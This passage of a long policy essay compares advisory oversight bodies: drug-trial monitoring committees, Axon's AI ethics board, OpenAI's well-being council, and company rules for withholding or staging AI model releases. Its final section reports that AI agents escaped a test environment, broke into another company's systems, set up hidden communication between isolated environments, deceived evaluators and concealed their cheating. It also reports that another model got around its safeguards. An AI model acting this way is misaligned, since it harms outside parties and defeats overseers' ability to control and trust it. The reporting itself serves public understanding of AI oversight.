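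A different committee could have given the warning much earlier. In late 1999 it was monitoring a Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. According to a 2007 NPR timeline, its members learned that 79 patients taking rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. The committee let the trial continue, although the statistical evidence of a difference was stronger than Pfizer's committee had in 2006. The rough calculation used for torcetrapib gives a z-score of about 3.5 for the Merck trial.

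The committee reasoned that naproxen might have been protecting the heart, in which case rofecoxib could have looked dangerous only by comparison. A z-score can show that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but without a placebo group, the members could not tell which drug was responsible.

The members did ask Merck to plan an analysis of the heart data before the trial ended. NPR reported that Merck resisted, then agreed to count events reported by 10 February 2000, about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, the trial's main subject. The published paper left out three heart attacks among rofecoxib patients that came after the cut-off, and in 2005 the journal's editors issued an expression of concern about this.

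### When sponsors act without their committee's advice

Sponsors have also stopped trials that their committees had not advised them to stop. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, the NIH tested whether oestrogen pills prevented heart disease in women who had had a hysterectomy. The pills increased the risk of stroke and did not reduce heart disease. The committee's members could not agree on whether to end the trial, and the NIH ended it in February 2004.

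A sponsor can also stop a trial for commercial reasons. The sponsor of CONVINCE, which compared a blood pressure drug with older treatments in more than 16,000 patients, did so two years early, as Black and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2003. The patients had taken on the risks of a trial that could no longer answer its question properly, and an editorial in the same issue called the decision a broken pact with them.

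A sponsor can also reverse its decision to stop. In March 2019 Biogen and its partner Eisai ended two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an interim analysis suggested that the trials would fail. The trials stayed stopped, but within months Biogen resumed developing the drug, having examined data that arrived after the analysis's cut-off and decided that one of the trials had shown a benefit. Biogen applied for approval, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021 over the objections of its own outside advisers. Biogen gave the drug up in 2024.

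None of these sponsors kept giving patients a drug after its committee had advised stopping because of harm. Sponsors may very rarely refuse such advice, but the public record does not allow a reliable estimate of how often they do. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, has only an optional field for whether a trial has a committee. The FDA recommends that committees keep the minutes of their closed sessions confidential until the trial ends. It also recommends that sponsors report safety recommendations to the agency, but does not ask them to publish the advice they reject. Torcetrapib and rofecoxib are well known because the companies complied and lost a great deal, so these cases cannot show how other sponsors behave.

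### What gives the advice its force?

FDA has little direct part in the decision. In 2006 it wrote that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor whether to accept a recommendation to stop. It can suspend a trial that puts patients at unreasonable risk, but it seldom needs to do so to make a sponsor follow a recommendation. Sponsors must report serious side effects, so they generally can't reject a warning about them in private. A sponsor that rejected such a warning would later have to ask FDA to approve the drug.

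The sponsor also depends on doctors and hospitals. Doctors in a trial have a duty to their patients, and a hospital's ethics committee may act on a recommendation to stop even if the sponsor does not. Pfizer could not have continued ILLUMINATE without the hundred or so hospitals and clinics running it. Their staff had no share in torcetrapib's future profits and would have had to explain to patients why they were still being given the drug.

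Liability also puts pressure on sponsors to follow their committees. If a sponsor ignored its committee, the written recommendation would be strong evidence against it in court. Consent forms would not fully protect the sponsor, because patients can only accept risks they have been told about, and American rules forbid forms that waive the right to sue for negligence. Berenson did expect Pfizer to avoid lawsuits like those Merck faced over Vioxx, because the torcetrapib deaths occurred in a trial and trial patients sign forms acknowledging the risks. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of its Vioxx cases.

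The preset boundary makes it harder to reject the committee's advice. Before anyone knew the results, Pfizer had accepted that a p-value of 0.01 for deaths would be grounds for action. To reject the advice, its executives would have had to explain why they no longer accepted a standard they had agreed to when they expected the drug to succeed. The Harvard committee's call for public consultation in Sweden set no such standard.

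Keeping the results from the sponsor's staff also helps, because they cannot build a case against stopping as the results get worse. Pfizer quoted Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, calling the news "totally unexpected". Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that nobody at the company had seen the data before 2 December. Executives who have watched a problem develop for months may have already explained it away, and may have made public promises that are hard to withdraw.

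The arrangement also protects the sponsor. Kindler praised torcetrapib to investors the day before the committee met. If he had been receiving monthly death counts, shareholders could have accused him of misleading them. FDA lists protection from such problems among the advantages of an independent committee, which helps explain why companies appoint committees the law does not require.

Committee members can take concerns outside the company, at least when a government agency shares responsibility for the trial. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that the figure might rest on outdated data, and the institute made the complaint public. Within days AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76%. A committee that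 answers only to a company, under a confidentiality agreement, would find it harder to raise concerns outside the company.

### How independent are the committees?

Critics can point out that the sponsor chooses the members, pays them and tells them what to examine. The FDA concedes that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" for these reasons. The agency also wants some members, especially the chair, to have served on committees before, which gives people who hope for further appointments a reason to avoid seeming difficult. In Merck's naproxen trial, NPR reported that the committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and that he signed a paid consulting contract with the company soon afterwards. This does not prove that his judgement was affected, and the committee had a scientific reason to continue the trial. But outsiders could not be sure whether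 the scientific reason or the chair's financial ties explained the decision.

FDA's main reply is that a stricter definition of independence would exclude the people who know most. Specialists in a disease have usually worked with some of the companies that develop drugs for it, and a committee of outsiders might miss a problem that an expert would recognise. The agency therefore allows past contact with the sponsor but advises against any continuing financial relationship apart from payment for committee work. In the 2024 draft, FDA extends this advice to ties with the sponsor's direct competitors, whose consultants might be too quick to stop a trial, but the sponsor still vets the members.

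The statistician who prepares the data can also compromise the trial. Sponsors often prefer to use their own employee, who knows the trial well and is subject to the company's quality checks. But someone who has seen the results may reveal them when discussing changes to the trial, even by a facial expression. The FDA prefers an outside statistician for this reason, although it acknowledged in 2006 that one under contract to the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

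Secrecy rules also work only if the sponsor follows them. Orexigen, which made Contrave, disclosed the promising early heart results in a patent filing in March 2015, while the trial was still running. The trial ended ahead of schedule that May, so it never produced the full data that could have settled whether the drug was safe for the heart.

Excluding people with strong views about a treatment also has a drawback, because it keeps out both the drug's enthusiasts and the sceptics who might be quickest to notice that it was doing harm. FDA's reason for excluding both groups is that they may not be able to review the data objectively.

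## Company ethics boards without a veto: Axon and OpenAI

Axon's and OpenAI's advisers could not bind the companies, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The two companies also faced no outside check comparable to the regulators and hospitals that can act on a monitoring committee's warning if a drug company ignores it. Axon nevertheless kept facial recognition off its body cameras for six years after its board advised against it, and paused work on a Taser-armed drone four days after announcing the project. It later returned to both ideas. OpenAI shelved erotic chat about two months after its advisers opposed it, but by then the company had several other reasons.

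### The terms of Axon's board

Axon chose the first members of its AI ethics board in 2018, and existing members suggested and approved later ones. By mid-2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. They described their working arrangements in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some members declined the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later chaired it.

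In return, Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it. It also promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Employees could take their concerns to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited onto its ethics board declined, some because they would have had to sign confidentiality agreements. In April 2018, 42 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the new board. They wanted it to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical regardless of safeguards, and to give most weight to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. The experts who joined were therefore among the more moderate of Axon's critics.

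### What Axon promised on facial recognition

The board spent more time on facial recognition than on any other product. It considered three uses that it expected to be relatively uncontroversial, but found difficulties with each: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose relatives had registered them, and spotting people on a short most-wanted list. The members could not establish how often police stop drivers who are not carrying their licence, so they could not estimate the benefit of identifying them. A wanted list could easily grow, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences. A false match might also lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous.

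The members thought claims that the technology was 99% accurate meant little unless the company specified the conditions. A body camera moves, often films from a distance and must work in poor light. Facial recognition was also more likely to match women, young people and people of colour with the wrong person, and more likely to miss a correct match for them.

The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, whether for body cameras or for its online evidence store. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. But Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, described a narrower commitment in public. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quoted him as saying that Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time".

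The board had asked Axon not to develop these products, but Smith promised only not to sell them "at this time." In 2025 he said that Axon had continued its laboratory research in the years since. That was consistent with his promise and, to some extent, with the board's advice, since the members had wanted Axon to work on making algorithms perform equally well for everyone. However, the promise left Axon free to prepare a product and to decide for itself when to start selling it.

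### The vote on the Taser drone

The board's next major dispute with Axon concerned Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. The board studied it for more than a year. Axon wanted to run a small pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The members who later resigned explained the reasons in the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* in January 2023.

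The majority accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. The board had drawn up a demanding list that would require a human to make every decision to fire, officers to try to calm the situation first, and police forces to get approval from elected legislators before using the weapon.

The majority doubted that police forces would keep to such rules. According to the Policing Project, officers had already misused ordinary Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint, and some forces did not enforce their policies or punish officers who broke them. The members also feared that police would use the drones disproportionately against Black and other marginalised communities. A research review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often police use force. If officers used the drone where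 they would otherwise have used no force, it could injure more people even while replacing some shootings.

The former members were also concerned about distance, citing research on military drones, whose operators see the target as a figure on a screen and often share the decision to fire with a team. These conditions might make operators feel less responsible and use force more readily, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

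The members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. A panel with a veto would have had less reason to do this. It was a sensible precaution for an advisory board, but it also meant the company could run the pilot and still claim to have followed some of the board's advice.

### Four days in June 2022

On 2 June, about a week after a gunman killed children and teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan. It would install Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, surround these sites with live-streaming cameras, and use AI to help detect attacks. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He had described something similar in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, in which a drone stops a gunman at a daycare centre within two seconds of the first shot. The board had never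 evaluated drones for mass shootings.

Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as Axon had promised its members it would. The board then publicly criticised the plan. Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, and that he had announced the plan partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman.

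Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day. Over the previous few weeks, the company had disregarded a formal vote, a private plea and a public rebuke, so the resignations seem to have prompted the pause. Other critics may have contributed, since Smith said the public discussion had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues. The project was also fairly easy to pause. Friedman thought the drone was a couple of years away even on Axon's best timetable.

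Balsamo reported that Smith complained the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. But Axon had announced the plan before asking for those questions, which weakens the complaint. The members were starting work on a public report about the original pilot when they resigned. In their resignation statement, which the Policing Project published, they described Axon's announcement as a failure to embrace the values they had tried to instil.

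The announcement also allowed the members to speak publicly, because their confidentiality agreements did not cover plans that Axon had made public. If Axon had quietly begun the pilot, members who resigned over it might have had to keep their reason secret.

### Would the drones have saved lives?

Axon's best argument was that American police kill many people they could have stopped without a gun. The company examined the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40% of them. It thought police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57%, and that the two technologies together might prevent up to 72%.

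Axon did not give The Markup any details of the analysis. The estimates also depend on a drone being nearby, working properly and reaching the suspect in time. Even if those assumptions hold, a list of fatal shootings can show only where a drone might have replaced a gun. It leaves out the much larger number of encounters in which officers did not shoot anyone, where the board's majority feared police would start using the drone. A careful pilot might have produced some of the missing evidence, which is the strongest reason to think the four members in the minority had a point. But the majority thought that deploying the weapon at all would be irresponsible while some forces did not hold their officers to account.

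The case for drones in schools was weaker. The system would have listened for gunshots, which raised questions about false alarms and constant surveillance of children. The former members warned that schools might use the extra cameras to punish minor misbehaviour, and pointed out that Black students are four times more likely to attend a heavily monitored school. Some members also thought the plan impractical and noted that it did nothing about access to powerful guns.

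The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolent responses to conflict, asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the drone project. It argued that the announcement had exposed the company to lawsuits and damaged its reputation. In reply, Axon repeated its estimates of how many lives drones could save.

### The replacement council

In September 2022, three months after the resignations, Axon introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are community leaders, academics and restorative justice advocates from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but it has fewer of the features that allowed the first board to embarrass the company.

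| | AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | An outside expert | An Axon executive vice president, as of 2023 |
| Products covered | AI and police technology with substantial ethical risks | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
| Rules | Axon published its promises to the board | None on Axon's website in September 2023 |
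| Public record | Three reports on particular technologies, then the former members' report on the drone | No reports on the website in September 2023; Axon later offered a report on the council's work in 2023 |
| Access for reporters | Members could discuss products that Axon had made public | Axon declined to make members available to The Markup |

The narrower remit has a reasonable explanation, since the first board had also found that it could not examine every product and wanted to see ideas early. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* similarly describes the new council as evaluating products at an early stage. But an early review is less useful to the public if nobody outside the company can learn which products the council saw or what it advised. The Markup also found that the first board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, and their old address led to Smith's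 letter about pausing the drone.

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 it said it saw longer-term opportunities to add "less-lethal" weapons to robots. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer whose drones and ground robots can carry a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September a spokesman said Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. He said the most interest came from areas of public safety where the drone could save the lives of officers and others. He did not say whether the new council was advising on it.

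By its 2022–2023 annual report, Axon had shipped customers none of the Taser drones that the board had voted against. But the company had never accepted the board's reasons. It had paused the project in response to a public dispute, and within a year it was describing the idea as a long-term opportunity.

### The Edmonton trial

Axon returned to facial recognition on 3 December 2025, when up to 50 police officers in Edmonton began using it on their Axon cameras. This was the first police trial of Axon's system, and Axon (2025) said it was "not a launch".

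The Edmonton cameras used lists of about 7,000 people. About nine in ten of them (6,341) were listed because of a police warning on their record for reasons such as violence, weapons or a risk of escape, and another 724 because of a warrant for a serious crime, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), an Associated Press report. Axon's first board had considered a most-wanted list that was meant to be small, and its members had worried that such lists would expand.

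The police built in some protection against false matches. The software ran whenever an officer was recording, but in "Silent Mode", so officers received no alerts. Trained staff checked possible matches later. After the test, the police would delete the still images used for matching and keep the original video under their normal rules, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025).

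The trial could measure how often the software found the right person, but Silent Mode also kept it from testing whether alerts made officers safer, or more aggressive towards someone the software had wrongly identified. The police used the system only in daylight, so the trial could not test it at night. Midway through, a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned test. The police asked for three more weeks in January, but Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* could not establish whether they got them.

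Axon had declined to name the supplier of the face-matching software. CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information* (2026) identified it in April as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. But the British Standards Institution had given the company a mark of trust after an independent assessment, so the available evidence on bias was mixed.

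Friedman said Axon should publish its own evaluations. He wanted evidence that the technology had improved since 2019, public debate before a police force used it, and some clear indication of its benefits. Smith argued that accuracy had improved, that oversight rules were clearer, and that a trial outside the United States would provide independent insights. These are good reasons for some kind of test, and the first board had expected to revisit the question as the technology improved. But it had also said that no jurisdiction should adopt facial recognition without an open and democratic process. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 without objecting, while the public learned of it the day before it began.

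Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said that the police needed her approval before starting the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported that the police had submitted their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, and argued that the regulations required them only to submit it. McLeod replied that the law made no exception for pilots. Kate Robertson of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said that the trial had no legal basis. The chair of the police commission denied this. In the Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

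The police had published no results as of April 2026. The commission's chair expected a report before the force took any further action, including more testing in 2026. In October, Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Its listed features included scanning driving licences and translating speech. Facial recognition was not listed, but the company said the extra power would also support future AI tools.

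Competition does not fully explain Axon's change of mind. Its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it was also able to put facial recognition on body cameras but had chosen not to use it to proactively identify people. Like Axon in 2019, Motorola did not rule out doing so later.

### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on healthy uses of ChatGPT and of Sora, the company's video generator. The members included specialists in child development, psychology and digital mental health. The council's remit did not include decisions about releasing new models. In its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

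Some members had already informally helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. This kind of advice is easy to accept because it improves a product the company already intends to release.

Within hours of the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not the world's "moral police". He also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

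OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They thought erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent on the software and that children would find ways to access it. Some people had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

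Axon's board at least studied the drone for a year before voting on it. OpenAI's council gave its opinion three months after the chief executive announced the product. By then, changing course would have meant a public reversal.

The company missed its original launch date of December 2025, and in early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products, though it still intended to release adult mode eventually. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely and would first wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Some people inside the company had discussed dropping adult mode altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

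### Why did OpenAI shelve it?

OpenAI continued with the project after hearing the council's objection. Over the next two months, several other problems made the launch harder to justify.

The most basic problem was that the age check did not work well enough. OpenAI used AI to estimate users' ages instead of asking for identification, and at one stage the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that error rate about 12 million of them would have passed as adults. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, a slightly different measure that could include adults mistaken for children. With either figure, millions of teenagers might have been able to use adult mode.

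Engineers also struggled to make the models produce only legal erotica. OpenAI had trained the models to avoid sexual material. When it used data containing such material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. The company could not reliably block scenes involving children or people who had not consented. These problems would have delayed a responsible launch even if the council had supported the product.

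Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggested that this may have been the decisive objection. The timing offers some support, because OpenAI announced in the same week that it was closing Sora, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. The company was cutting back on consumer products more generally and shifting to tools for work.

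The lawsuits made the council's warning harder to dismiss as speculation. At least eight suits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleged that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI listed these cases among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

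Some employees also objected that erotica had little to do with OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. Others worried that users would become compulsive, seek increasingly extreme material, or neglect their real relationships. These concerns overlap with the council's, and it is unclear which group raised them first.

The best evidence that the advisers had some influence is OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the need for research on emotional attachment. That research would address the first harm the council had named, but it would not fix the age check or increase the product's profits. The advisers, perhaps together with employees, may therefore have affected what OpenAI said it needed to know before a launch. OpenAI did not say what findings would be sufficient, so, like Google Cloud with its credit-scoring deals, it kept the right to judge when its own condition had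 been met.

### Google's council, which never advised

Google created its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, after protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. The eight members were to consider questions such as whether Google should help improve military drones, but the council ended before it could disagree with the company about a product.

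Within days, more than 2,300 people had signed a letter demanding the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, whose views they called "anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant". Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

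Google failed to choose a panel that people would accept, and the episode provides no evidence about whether it would have followed the panel's advice. Google's employees had more influence than its advisers. Their protests had already led the company to withdraw from Project Maven and promise not to use its AI in weapons, and employees were also prominent in the campaign against the council. Axon also faced a hostile letter when it announced its board, but it kept the board and recruited more members. A year later, the board gave advice that Axon largely followed.

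### Resignation as leverage

When advisers resign in protest, the company loses the credibility they gave it, and the public learns that something serious has gone wrong. Axon's members could do the company unusual harm because three-quarters of them left together (one or two departures might have looked like a personal disagreement), two of Axon's own promises supported their complaint, and the country was already arguing about how to protect schools.

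The members could do this only once. While on the board, they could ask Axon's engineers detailed questions, and in 2019 they reported that the company had never refused to answer. By the time Axon resumed facial recognition in 2025, it had found other advisers, and Friedman had to ask through the press for evidence he might once have requested directly.

The nine members had reasons to resign. Axon had rejected their advice before, and staying would have helped it present the school drones as a product that experts were overseeing. Staying after Axon broke its promise to consult them would also have made their next threat to resign less believable. The main drawback of resigning was that they could no longer influence later decisions.

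Publishing advice has the advantage that a board can do it repeatedly. Axon's first board issued reports while its members were still in their posts, and in 2019 it asked the company to respond in public. This gave outsiders a written standard for judging the Edmonton trial six years later. OpenAI's council had no comparable report on adult mode. Its objection became known because somebody talked to the Wall Street Journal. Neither The Decoder nor The Next Web reported any resignations. An adviser who speaks to a reporter in confidence can stay and object again, but a company that fears leaks may tell its advisers less, or consult them later.

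Some of Axon's former advisers concluded that boards cannot replace legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned in 2022, told The Markup that ethics was good but that law had to be a "backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the board, thought that relying on companies to set up panels to address the harms of their own products was itself a problem. The board had already called on governments in 2019 to regulate facial recognition because companies could not be left to regulate themselves entirely.

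The European Union has since banned police from scanning faces in public in real time, except when investigating serious crimes. A rule like that applies whether or not a company's advisers are willing to resign. But someone also has to enforce the law before the technology is in use. In Edmonton, the cameras were already running when the privacy commissioner warned that her review might take longer than the month-long trial.

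## Withheld and staged releases of AI models

When AI companies have held back a whole model or paused training, the decision has come mostly from their own employees and internal committees. OpenAI's outside advisers did give an opinion on adult mode, but that is a single feature of ChatGPT. Like the staff committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM, these internal groups are developer-convened panels only in a loose sense.

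Like members of any internal board, these employees see more than outsiders would but have little protection if their advice is unwelcome. The company seldom publishes their recommendations. Outsiders usually learn of a halt from the company's announcement, so they can rarely tell whether an objection changed the plan.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time.

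| Parameters | Released |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI's staff made the decision and called it an experiment. By August, four outside groups were studying the models. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the generated text. These partners informed the later stages but had no vote on them.

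Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released that model in November, it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

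By then a replica of the full model was already public. On 22 August, two days after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and argued that anyone with similar resources could do the same. OpenAI had no way to make people outside the company wait, though it could persuade some. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy in July but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others.

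Critics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had shown GPT-2 to journalists before the announcement, and the press then ran stories about a text generator too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its work. OpenAI's defenders replied that researchers needed to practise restraint before someone built a model that was clearly dangerous.

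The lack of misuse does not settle the dispute, because it could mean either that the danger was never serious or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The first explanation seems more likely for GPT-2, since little misuse followed the Brown release either. The defenders' case for practising is harder to dismiss, although OpenAI had not said in advance how much misuse would have made it stop. Without such a limit, the experiment could hardly have led OpenAI to withhold the largest model for good.

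### Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its rules for managing the most severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews a model's test results and recommends what safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership can "approve or reject these recommendations". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision to release and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

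A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company will comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. These risks include contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help its Safety Advisory Group judge a proposed release, but it doesn't promise to.

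The powers of the board's Safety and Security Committee grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan, but agreed to it in return for commitments from OpenAI. The committee stayed with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

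On paper, this power is stronger than any that an outside ethics board at an AI company has had over a product. Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough to use it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, points out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second such director. The critics also cite a coalition that questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could do the job.

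### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust could therefore replace people who made bad decisions, but it could not veto a particular release.

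In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a company that paused alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate. The 2025 versions refer to internal councils on responsibility and on the safety of advanced AI. This requirement resembles the checkpoints that researchers accepted for the climate balloons, but Google's own staff decide whether a model passes.

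### The GPT-4 test in India

An internal review board can stop a release only if the people in charge of the launch submit it for review. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

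According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, an employee told an OpenAI director about the breach after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The test was small, and the safety board later approved the model, but neither the safety board nor OpenAI's directors had known about the test, so they could not object to it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers could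 exploit them.

Anthropic's staff tested the model, and its leadership decided to restrict it. The company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. This suggests that executives will sometimes hold back a product that their own rules would let them sell, but they can also lift a voluntary restriction when they choose. Anthropic set no end date but said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

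The restriction gave defenders only a limited head start, because Anthropic could not control its rivals. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI defines one sign of this level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

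Once Astra reached that level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow its development until suitable safeguards were in place. This written rule applied even though the tests were inconclusive, because OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model has not. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 4 September some organisations had access to the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web (2026). The rule had therefore slowed the model for about four weeks.

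### OpenAI's training pauses

Withholding a finished model from release does not prevent harm it causes during training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the agents had set up communication between supposedly isolated environments, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instruction. In a separate case that month, OpenAI paused internal use of another model, built to work for long periods, after incidents in which it got around its safeguards.

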